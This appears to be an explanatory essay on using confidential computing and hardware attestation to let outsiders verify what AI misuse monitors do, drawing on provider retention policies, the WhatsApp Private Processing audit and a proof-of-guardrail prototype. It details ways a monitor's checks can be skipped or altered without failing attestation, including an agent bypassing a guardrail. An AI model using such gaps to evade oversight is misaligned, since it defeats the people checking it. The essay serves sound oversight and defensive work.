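# Can confidential computing make AI safety monitors verifiable to outside parties?

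## AI monitors, and how a processor can vouch for the software it runs

Companies that serve large AI models over the internet also run monitors, programs that check users' messages and the models' answers for signs of misuse. A monitor is usually a classifier (a small model trained to score text for one kind of content) or a full language model with instructions about what to look for. It can block an exchange, flag it for a person to read, or log it. The provider (the company that serves the model) chooses the monitor and runs it on machines it owns or rents. Customers, auditors and regulators have little to go on except the provider's description of what the monitor does.

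Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that might change this. A processor with these features can run a program in a region of memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and it can sign a statement identifying the program it loaded there. Anyone who trusts the processor's maker can check the signature remotely. Cloud companies sell the technology mainly as a way to keep a customer's data secret from the people who run the servers. Using it to show outsiders what a safety monitor does is harder, because a monitor has to read that data.

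### What providers monitor and what they keep

The simplest monitors judge one exchange at a time and then discard it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes safety checks that work this way for customers who do not let the company store their data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now argue that such checks miss some of the worst cases. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can split the work into many innocent-looking tasks across several sessions and accounts, so that the plan is visible only in the full sequence. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) concludes that somebody has to store the traffic for a while so that software can compare sessions. Anthropic's monitors analyze a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological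 capabilities, and for signs that someone is using a customer's stolen login credentials. A person can then read the flagged material to confirm the misuse or clear a false alarm.

Customers object to having their traffic stored, and providers have changed their storage terms several times in 2026. According to *ChatGPT API vs Consumer Tiers*, a web guide with no named author, OpenAI keeps API traffic for 30 days by default to monitor for abuse. The API is the interface through which a customer's own programs send requests to a model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two exceptions. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. Zero Data Retention does the same and also disables the setting that lets a program ask OpenAI to store a response. Even then, some API functions are not eligible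 for zero retention and may still store the data they need to work.

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after serving them. The provider still analyzes the text before discarding it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains.

Anthropic offered zero retention too, and then narrowed it. From June 9, 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The change affected organizations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic was already storing consumer conversations. Other models stayed under the old terms, which also have exceptions. Anthropic's privacy pages exclude beta products and the Workbench,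 a testing tool in its developer console, from zero retention unless the customer has agreed otherwise with the company. Anthropic also keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it caches some data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for answers in a fixed structure.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced a partial retreat called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the activity logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes the traffic and sends any flag to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. Until the system was ready, eligible customers got zero retention on the models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic amended its June policy to mention the exemption. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the public beta opened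 in November. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes customers in the beta investigating the alerts internally.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI says the system does this while keeping zero retention in place. It would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

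### The disputes of autumn 2026

Anthropic lost some trust among large customers because of the June policy. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms doing sensitive work were demanding new guarantees or reducing their use. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) describes three companies' responses. Nvidia was limiting Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense and intelligence contractor, had barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which offers outside models through its own software, wanted a zero-retention guarantee that Anthropic could never revoke.

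The demand for irrevocability makes sense because Anthropic had just changed what customers' zero-retention agreements covered when a new class of model arrived. 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, adds that Anthropic also keeps the right to withdraw the customer-storage option, and that a large American utility gave up testing Fable on core power infrastructure when it could not get an irrevocable promise. None of this is evidence that Anthropic misused a log. The company says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but customers had no way to confirm that.

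On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, by proving that solutions to the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

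OpenAI later said publicly that it had not accessed the two mathematicians' specific data while pursuing the proof, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). It thought this unlikely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the two approaches appeared to be different. Still, the admission is odd to read as a customer, because OpenAI itself could not fully account for where the data had gone.

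That dispute was about training and may not have involved a monitor. But a monitor's log can also hold a copy of someone's unpublished draft, and an outsider can only ask about it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes both disputes as being about whether a vendor's promise not to look is enough or customers need proof that the vendor cannot. A monitor has to look, so the customer instead needs evidence about what it does with the data it reads.

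### Who wants to check what

A business customer mostly wants to know where its data goes. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reduces this to where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps the data, and what it does with them. The banks that advised Anthropic wanted more detail, including what automated review can and cannot see and when, if ever, a person may look. One bank describes the resulting arrangement as a split in which it has custody of the logs and Anthropic operates the detection. Custody is useful because it lets the bank inspect everything in its own storage account, but custody alone does not let the bank see what the detection software copies elsewhere while reading the logs.

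A regulator might have nearly the opposite worry, that the monitor does not always run. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests preventing misuse by requiring every run of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, instead of collecting people's chats. A regulator who adopted such a rule would want evidence that the filter runs on every server, including for the provider's largest client. An independent auditor could work for either side, and could perhaps read source code that the provider will not publish. Gloria Z says the auditor's technical check is very similar to the one a user's own app makes when it connects to such a service. If so, companies may already be building much of the technology a regulator needs into products for privacy-minded customers.

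"The monitor is verifiable" therefore bundles together several claims, and a provider could keep some of them while breaking others:

1. *Identity.* The machine loaded the software that the provider declared. A provider breaks this claim if it shows an auditor one classifier and installs another.
2. *Execution.* That software ran on this particular exchange. A provider breaks it if the monitor times out on a long conversation and the server sends the answer anyway, marked as checked.
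3. *Scope.* The monitor sought and reported only what the provider declared. A provider breaks it if a monitor for bioweapons requests also flags every customer who mentions switching to a competitor.
4. *Retention.* The provider kept nothing else and sent nothing else out. A provider breaks it if an error log quietly collects the full text of prompts.
5. *Coverage.* No traffic goes around the monitor. A provider breaks it if it serves one favored client from a machine that has no monitor at all.

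Customers will care most about scope and retention, while regulators will care most about execution and coverage. Everyone needs to verify identity, because reading a monitor's code is pointless if the servers run different software.

### How the hardware produces a statement that outsiders can check

Encryption has protected data on disks and networks for years, but according to Kerner, a prompt sits unencrypted in memory while a machine processes it. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access can then read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) follows the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in defining confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing on them inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment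 (TEE). A TEE is a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and from other software.

Purely mathematical methods could provide similar guarantees without requiring anyone to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at realistic scale and speed. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a particular model produced an output, but Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Hardware is the practical candidate for now for a monitor that has to read live traffic.

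When an ordinary server powers on, a small program in the chip's read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads an operating system or hypervisor, which starts the applications. The lower layers control the higher ones. For example, a hypervisor allocates memory to the virtual machines above it and can read all of that memory. So whoever controls the host, meaning the machine's operator together with the software the operator runs outside any trusted execution environment (TEE), can normally read everything on the machine.

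A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. The processor tracks which memory belongs to the protected region and blocks access from outside, even by the operating system's kernel. It also disables debugging tools, such as breakpoints and traces, that an operator could otherwise use to watch the program or alter it while it runs.

Isolation inside the processor is not quite enough, because most of a server's memory sits on separate chips physically connected to it. In the common designs, the processor therefore encrypts data before sending it to those chips, using a key that it generates itself and holds in registers no software can read. The hypervisor can still allocate and move memory, but it can read only ciphertext. Gloria Z cautions that encryption does not hide which addresses the program accesses or when.

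So far an outsider has learned nothing. A perfectly sealed region could hold perfectly sealed spyware. To find out what is inside, the outsider needs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what the machine loaded into the TEE at launch. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used function SHA-256, in such a way that nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same hash. When software loads in stages, the hardware folds each stage into a running value:

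M(new) = H( M(old) ‖ H(stage) )

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the running value but cannot set it to a number it chooses. The final value therefore depends on every stage and the order in which they loaded, and a malicious stage that loads late cannot erase the record that it loaded.

To send this measurement to a remote checker, the TEE produces an attestation on request. This is a report that contains the measurement and details of the chip's own firmware, signed with a key that the hardware protects. The report also has a field that the program inside the TEE can fill. A checker can send a random number and require it to appear in that field, which rules out a replay of an earlier, genuine report. The program can also put the hash of a public encryption key there. A user who encrypts a prompt with that key then knows that only the holder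 of the matching private key can decrypt it, and that the program measured in the report supplied the key's hash.

Anyone can make a key and sign a hash with it, so a signature proves very little unless a certificate chain links its key to the chip's maker. The maker fuses a unique secret into each chip and certifies that chip's attestation key. On AMD's server processors, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key specific to one chip and its firmware version. The chip signs its reports with that last key. The party at the top of the chain, together with its key, is the root of trust. An outsider who accepts AMD's root key can use the chain to check that a report came from a particular processor, without physical access to it.

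The checker verifies the signatures, confirms that the firmware is a version it accepts and that debugging is off, and then compares the measurement in the report with the one it expects, called the reference value. The checker either computes the reference value by building the published code itself or gets it from someone it trusts.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched a commercial service along these lines in September 2026. Kerner reports that Cohere registers its reference values (also called golden values) with Intel's Trust Authority, so that Intel can confirm at startup that a machine matches the approved configuration. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report. It also plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Publication matters because, while the code stays private, a match shows only that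 the machine runs what Cohere approved, and customers have to trust Cohere's description of that software. Kerner could not establish whether the verification happens once at startup or on every request.

### A one-character change

Suppose a provider publishes a monitor whose settings file contains a single character. The monitor discards each transcript after reading it if the character is 0, and keeps a copy if it is 1. An auditor reads the code, accepts the 0 setting, and calculates the reference value. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the settings file loads last, and let M₀ be the running value just before it loads.

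The SHA-256 hash of the character 0 begins 5feceb66. The hash of the character 1 begins 6b86b273. (Anyone can repeat this on a laptop, provided that the text editor does not slip in a line break.) The two files differ by one character and their hashes have no visible relation to each other. Now somebody at the provider changes the 0 to a 1 and restarts the machine:

| | Last step of the measurement |
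|---|---|
| Auditor's reference value | H( M₀ ‖ 5feceb66… ) |
| Value in the chip's report | H( M₀ ‖ 6b86b273… ) |

The chip is genuine, so its signature verifies and the certificate chain leads to the maker. The report is also truthful. The check fails only at the last step, when the customer's software compares the two numbers, finds that they do not match, and refuses to send the prompt.

A failed check shows the customer only that the software differs from the auditor's version. The difference could be a changed retention setting or a spelling correction in an error message. Honest providers change their software often, and someone has to justify a new reference value for each change. The example also assumed that the auditor could read the monitor, but a provider may refuse to allow this for fear of teaching people how to evade it.

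### The hardware families

Several products work on this general plan, and they differ in how much they enclose and in who signs.

Intel SGX protects a single program. Early versions gave that program little memory, and developers had to write software specially for it.

AMD SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and providers can move existing software into one with few changes. However, the guest operating system enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

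Intel TDX does much the same on Intel's processors. Intel calls the protected machine a trust domain. TDX stores the measurement of the machine's initial contents separately from the registers that later stages of the software can extend.

AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that Amazon cloud customers split off from servers they already rent. An enclave has no disk or network connection of its own, only a local channel to the parent server. Amazon builds the underlying system, operates the cloud and signs the attestation, so the company that operates the machine is also the root of trust.

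Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that the main processor's protections do not cover. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with the H100 chip. In this mode, the GPU isolates its memory, produces its own attestation under NVIDIA's certificate chain, and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. If the monitor is itself a large language model, a checker will usually need attestation reports for both the GPU and the main processor, which come from different makers. Gloria Z notes that frontier models do not fit in a single TEE, so a checker may need many reports.

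All of these products assume that the chip does what its maker designed it to do, and researchers have successfully attacked several of them.

### What a valid report leaves open

The word "attestation" can mislead. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for technical assurances about a system in general, such as an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. A chip's attestation contains a hash, some version numbers and a signature, none of which shows how well a monitor catches dangerous requests.

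An example from Gloria Z shows that a matching software hash does not guarantee privacy. A user wants to run an OpenClaw bot, an AI agent, in private. They put it in a Nitro Enclave and confirm through attestation that the enclave holds exactly their own software image. However, the bot gets its answers from Claude, so it sends the user's prompts to Anthropic, outside the enclave. This happens even though the hardware works and the software has no bug, because sending the prompts out is part of the bot's normal operation.

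A monitor and the settings file in the earlier example raise the same difficulty. If the monitor had fetched its 0 or 1 over the network after launch, the measurement would have been the same for both values. Attestation establishes what the machine loaded, which is most of the identity claim if someone can connect the hash to code they understand. The other claims need further arguments, any of which can fail even when every signature is valid. The execution claim needs an argument that the loaded code processed this exchange. Scope and retention need an argument about everything the code could report, store or send. Coverage concerns other machines, and the report contains no information about them.

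## From a hash to a known monitor

A measurement identifies a monitor only if the reference value comes from known software. Identifying the monitor therefore depends mostly on work people do before the machine starts, and a provider can skip parts of that work while its chips still produce valid reports.

The best-documented attempts come from services that answer prompts or summarize messages, but a provider that wanted to prove which monitor it runs would need the same chain of evidence. Meta, Cohere and Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, have published their designs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference (running a model inside a TEE), and that neither Google nor Amazon offers it through its main model API.

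### The links between source code and the chip's report

Linking a hash to a known monitor starts with source code that someone other than the provider can read. Without that code, a customer can confirm only that the monitor hasn't changed.

However, the measurement covers the binary that a compiler produces from the source code. An auditor who has read the source still has to show that the provider's binary came from it, usually by compiling the source again and comparing the results. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, compiler version and settings always give the same output, byte for byte. Ordinary builds often are not reproducible for trivial reasons, such as the compiler inserting the date or the path of the developer's folder. An auditor who has only the two hashes then cannot tell whether they differ for a reason like that or because of a backdoor.

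Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often outsiders can make this comparison. They collected 115 deployments of TEE software, most from a public list of open-source projects for Intel SGX and the rest from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. In 88 cases the developers had not published both source code and a reference value, so there was nothing to compare. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27. They matched seven measurements using public documentation alone, and three more after the developers supplied unpublished information. They could not trace the attestation reports of the remaining 105 deployments, or 91 percent, back to source code.

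Of 12 SGX developers interviewed, ten neither prioritized reproducibility nor considered it during development. The sample leans heavily toward open-source SGX projects, and a provider whose customers demand proof would have more reason to make its builds reproducible. Still, the interviews show that people routinely deploy attestation without the reproducible builds that let outsiders match the hash to source code.

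A customer could instead trust whoever compiled the code. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes running the build inside a TEE, so that the hardware signs a statement linking a hash of the source code to the finished binary. Nobody has to reproduce the build, but the customer relies on the same kind of hardware for both the build and the running monitor. Tinfoil has GitHub's servers build each release and record the expected measurement in Sigstore, a public log managed by the Linux Foundation. Tinfoil acknowledges in its documentation that a log entry shows which binary GitHub built but does not prove that the binary matches the published source. The company therefore also keeps the build reproducible, so that an auditor can repeat it occasionally while customers use the logged value every day.

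Suppose a provider publishes an honest monitor but prepares a second version to spy on one customer. If the customer's software accepts only measurements that appear in the public log, the provider has to put the second version where others can find it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build, though it does not guarantee that anybody inspected the software.

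Logs usually rely on a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect tampering. An operator can still show one history to the customer and another to the researchers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack a split view. To catch it, readers have to compare what they received, or independent witnesses have to vouch for one version.

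Meta's log for WhatsApp is simpler. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), Cloudflare keeps an append-only list of hashes and signs each entry, without a Merkle tree. Users therefore depend on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta argues that two companies would have to collude to cheat them.

Publication can also come too late. Meta may hold back a binary, typically for up to 90 days, while it contains a security fix that a vendor has not yet announced. Its machine images expire after three weeks, so an embargoed image could go into service and expire before any outside researcher had seen it. Meta would have left a record, which is a deterrent, but the image would already have handled messages by the time researchers could inspect it.

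The last step depends on the program that compares the two values. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that does this, so its users also have to trust the app. Solstone, a journaling program that can send work to a model on confidential hardware, compiles the accepted values into its open-source client. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, point out that the company cannot change what a customer's copy accepts without visibly shipping everyone a new release. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a checking program that customers run in their own environment. On AMD machines, this program examines the processor's evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's Trust Authority examines the evidence. The program checks before each session, which answers Kerner's open question about whether Cohere verifies only at startup. Cohere now describes its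 serving code as open source and reproducible.

A checker can accept more software than it should. Intel SGX reports include a hash of the developer's signing key next to the measurement, and a checker that looks only at the key will accept anything the provider signs, including later versions of the monitor. Tinfoil's customers face a milder form of this problem. If they name only a code repository, their software accepts any currently valid release from it. They can pin one exact release, but that feature is in beta.

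Solstone acknowledges that it has no outside log, that every key signing its public records sits inside a boundary it controls, and that no independent party has rebuilt its machine image or audited its design. In November 2026 it put a new image into service because the old one had two security flaws, but it kept the old image running while customers updated. A current client may connect to either. If it connects to the old image, the check succeeds and correctly identifies the software, even though that software has the flaws.

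### Settings and files outside the measurement

Many settings load after launch, like the 0 or 1 fetched over the network, so the measurement doesn't cover them. Suppose a monitor scores each exchange between 0 and 1 for signs of cyberattack planning and flags anything above 0.80. If the machine reads that threshold from a file after launch, an operator can raise it to 0.99 and stop most of the flags. The same applies to a language model's written instructions and to its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its answers.

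Meta paid the security firm Trail of Bits to examine this problem before launching Private Processing, which uses AI models in confidential virtual machines to summarize WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Two of the high-severity findings in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) involved data that the host could change without making attestation fail, because the measurement didn't cover it. The system read some settings, called environment variables, from a file that the host supplied after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta with access to the host could have used them to run other code inside the protected machine and record messages. The measurement also left out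 ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so whoever controlled the hypervisor could have supplied false tables and gained access to protected memory.

To fix these flaws, Meta now allows only a fixed set of environment variables and checks the form of each value. For the hardware tables, it added the expected hash to the launch measurement, and the machine's start-up code checks the real tables against it. Trail of Bits's general rule is that software in a TEE must either measure data or treat it as potentially hostile. In a monitor, checking the form of a threshold would not be enough, since 0.99 would pass even if it were too high.

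The full audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes several more breaks in the identity chain. Machines checked their models and prompts against the log, but the main service started even when the check failed. The machines that ran language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. The WhatsApp app would accept a measurement from a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed all of these before launch.

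Meta only partly fixed the lack of reproducible builds, which the auditors also rated as high severity. They believed that in the version they first reviewed, a single engineer could have inserted malicious code that even Meta's security staff would be very unlikely to discover. Meta responded by automating its builds, recording where each component came from, and publishing more source code. These changes improved Meta's control over its own engineers, but outsiders still could not rebuild the images, so they could not confirm from the source code what the machines run.

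In total, Meta resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and left eight open, all of low or informational severity. Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or kept it afterwards. The audit is decent evidence for this system at one time. It also gives reason to worry about other systems, because a large company's security engineers built this one to guard against insiders and still left important inputs out of the measurement.

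One of the open issues would matter more for a monitor than it does for WhatsApp. Meta logs a single hash for each folder of private files, such as prompts. That hash covered the files' contents but not their names, so the same contents could serve different purposes under one approved hash. Meta answered that the private files contain no code that could run on the machine. That is a reasonable reply if the worry is that a file might leak messages, but a monitor's instructions determine what it flags even though they are only text. A provider could use this kind of gap to change the monitor's target without changing the log.

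### Extending the measurement to settings, weights and GPUs

Tinfoil has a fairly complete answer to the problem of late-loading files. Its configuration file names the software packages to run, the machine image, and a hash that stands for the model's weights. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains that the company places a hash of this file in the kernel command line, a short text that the operating system receives when it starts. The processor measures that text, which gives a chain:

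launch measurement ← hash of the configuration file ← root hash of the model weights

A change to any item changes everything to its left. At startup, a program inside the TEE confirms that the configuration file on disk matches the measured hash.

The weights are too large to measure at launch, so Tinfoil builds a Merkle tree over them, with each block of the disk as one entry. The operating system checks every block against the root hash as it reads it. In a binary tree over a million blocks, each check takes about 20 hashing steps, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. If an operator alters a single weight, the block containing it fails the check.

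At startup, the boot program also asks each NVIDIA GPU for its attestation and stops the machine if the GPU is not in confidential mode. A customer who verifies the processor's report is relying on that boot program, whose code the processor measured, to have checked the GPU properly. Solstone's client instead checks the GPU's evidence directly, on the user's own device.

A provider could put a monitor's threshold and its list of flag categories into such a configuration file. Every change would then produce a new measurement and require a new release and a restart, which would be tiresome for a team that tunes its monitor daily. To handle frequent changes, Meta's machines instead load prompts and models after launch, check each one against the log, and attach the proofs to every attestation. The October 2026 white paper lists a separate log entry for "thresholds for integrity checks", which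 is close to what a misuse monitor would need.

Some data stays outside Tinfoil's measurement by design. Customers who run their own software on Tinfoil can add an encrypted disk that survives restarts. The host cannot read or alter the disk's contents, but it can restore an older copy. If a monitor kept its list of known attack patterns on such a disk, a dishonest host could replace the list with last month's version.

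### When the provider will not publish the monitor

This assumes that someone outside the company is allowed to read the monitor. Providers have a good reason to refuse. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can test rewordings of a forbidden request on their own computer until one gets through, and the provider has no account to suspend.

The hash of a secret monitor is still useful. If it is in a public log, customers can confirm that they all get the same version and that it has not changed since a given date. The hash also limits what the provider can later claim the code was. If a court demands the code a year later, the provider has to produce a file that matches the hash, not a more innocent one written for the occasion. But when a customer sends a prompt, they cannot learn from the hash what the program does, and the hardware would protect even a harmful program from interference.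 *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of unknown code inside the protected region copying all of a user's data to the outside.

Gloria Z sets a strict standard that every part of a deployment should come from an artifact the public can audit, but acknowledges that this conflicts with companies' wish to protect their techniques. A provider can respond by publishing the monitor anyway, showing it to an auditor, or publishing only the program around it.

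**Publishing the monitor** still requires the customer to trust the hardware, the build, and the people who read the code. Most customers will not read it themselves, but Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled users could do so and publish verified reference values for everyone else. Publishing also helps misusers, and how much it helps them depends heavily on which parts of the monitor are published. The code that deletes a transcript is almost no use to an attacker, while the weights of a bioweapons classifier could help a good deal.

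**An auditor's signature** lets the provider keep those weights confidential. The auditor inspects the monitor under a nondisclosure agreement and signs its measurement, and the customer's software accepts only signed measurements. The customer has to trust the auditor's competence and its independence from the company that pays it. The auditor also has to compile the code itself or supervise the build, because signing a measurement supplied by the provider wouldn't show that the binary was built from the inspected source.

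Speed may be the harder problem. Meta releases a new base image for its machines about once a week, and the Trail of Bits review took 12 engineer-weeks. No auditor can repeat a review like that for every release, so in practice an auditor would examine the changes and rely on earlier work for the rest. Hess and colleagues recommended that a contracted reviewer do this for binaries that Meta cannot publish promptly, and publicly attest to the result. Software could take over some of the testing, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running an auditor's tests inside a TEE. Approvals must also be revocable when someone finds a flaw. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn artifacts every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours, so a machine cannot rely on an old list for long.

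**Publishing only the surrounding program** lets outsiders read the code that receives an exchange, passes it to the secret classifier, and handles the classifier's answer. They can confirm that the classifier has no network connection, that the program accepts only a category and a severity from it, and that the program then discards the text. Meta's system comes close to this. Meta releases the binaries to eligible researchers and keeps the models and system prompts private, but records their hashes in the log. Contracted reviewers can read the private files under a nondisclosure agreement.

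The arrangement works only if the published code controls what the secret part can do. Trail of Bits found that Meta stored its models in a file format that can contain executable code, so a doctored model file could have sent messages out of the protected machine. Meta switched to software that does not load such files. If a provider's secret monitor includes a program as well as weights, the published code has to confine that program, and the customer has to trust that the confinement works.

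Even with sound confinement, the customer learns where the text goes but very little about what the classifier looks for. A secret classifier could report every mention of a competitor as "cyber, high severity", and the open program around it would pass the report along correctly. Some designs give customers a chance to notice. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes one such system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more, but customers receive the full alerts, so their staff could at least spot ones that make no sense.

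For a misuse monitor, the most workable choice is probably to publish the surrounding program and have an auditor sign the hashes of the secret weights and instructions. The auditor then has much less to inspect at each release, and the public can check the code that handles the data. The auditor can read a page of instructions in a few minutes, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the auditor has to run the classifier on examples to find out what it does.

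## Whether the monitor ran, and whether it works

An auditor can inspect a monitor and sign its hash without learning whether any particular conversation went through it. The machine measures its software when loading it. After that, a busy server might skip the monitor or send an answer before the monitor has finished checking it. To support the claim that the monitor ran, a provider needs evidence about each exchange.

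### A signed report for each answer

The most direct attempt to produce this evidence comes from *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts with a user who is chatting with an AI agent that a stranger operates. The stranger claims to run a guardrail, which is a monitor that can also block answers or restrict the agent's tools. Publishing the whole agent would let the user check this claim, but it would also reveal the agent's instructions, which are a trade secret.

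Jin and colleagues therefore put a public program, the wrapper, between the user and the private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and it works as follows:

1. The developer starts the wrapper inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
2. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input, which the measurement does not cover.
3. When a user sends a prompt x, the wrapper runs the agent and puts its tool calls and outputs through the guardrail, which yields an answer r.
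4. The wrapper computes the hash H(x, r) and places it in the field of the attestation report that software can fill. The hardware signs the report.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the reference value for the published wrapper, and recomputes H(x, r) from the prompt they sent and the answer they received.

The hardware will sign any hash the wrapper gives it, so the proof depends on what the public code does. Anyone can read that code and confirm that it requests a report only after the guardrail has checked the answer. They can also see whether, when the guardrail times out, the wrapper sends the answer anyway and marks it as checked.

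The agent loads after the measurement, so an agent that could run its own commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents made up of prompts, which contain no executable code. At a large provider, the secret input could be the main model, which is also mostly data if its file format cannot carry code. Meta's original format could carry code.

The prototype runs OpenClaw agents in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, so the guardrail can inspect everything that passes between them. Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by altering a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time. This is reassuring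 about the implementation, but a hash or a signature would be expected to catch such changes. Someone seriously trying to cheat would look for a bug in the wrapper instead.

Running inside the enclave slowed everything down by 25 to 38 percent:

| Average time | Ordinary server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms |
| Writing the answer it checks | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms |
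| Fact check by Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms |
| Writing the answer it checks | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms |

Creating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same bot. The difference is eighteenfold mainly because an enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. It would matter much less to a provider that already uses large servers.

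A provider could also avoid requesting a hardware report for every answer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which adds no delay to individual requests. The wrapper could create a signing key at startup, put the hash of the public key in that one report, and then sign each H(x, r) with the key. The user would get the same assurance, and each answer would require only an ordinary digital signature.

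### Gaps in the execution evidence

Jin and colleagues used the open model Llama Guard 3 as a safety guardrail, but it ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosted models, so the attestation report covers the code that made the call but not the weights that produced the verdict. The wrapper can check OpenRouter's certificate, which lets a user know that the call reached the real service, but the user still has to trust that service to run Llama Guard 3 and not a cheaper model. If a provider built its monitor this way, the outside service might be another of the provider's own servers, and customers would again have to trust the provider. The provider can fix this by running the monitor's weights inside a TEE and including their hash in the measurement.

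Jin and colleagues also put a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users can ask for a report during the chat. The bot's hash covers the answer but not the user's message, so a report might prove that the guardrail approved the words "Yes, that should be fine" without proving what the question was. The full design also includes the prompt in the hash, which a misuse monitor needs because a harmless-looking answer can be dangerous in reply to some questions.

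Other difficulties come from how large services work. Chatbots usually stream their answers word by word, but the prototype turned streaming off. Jin and colleagues say that guardrails for streamed text would be compatible with the scheme, but a report that covers the complete answer can arrive only after the user has read most of it. The prototype is even further from covering monitors that compare many sessions. These may read an exchange hours after the answer went out, so the provider would need a second report showing that the later analysis took place and which exchanges it included.

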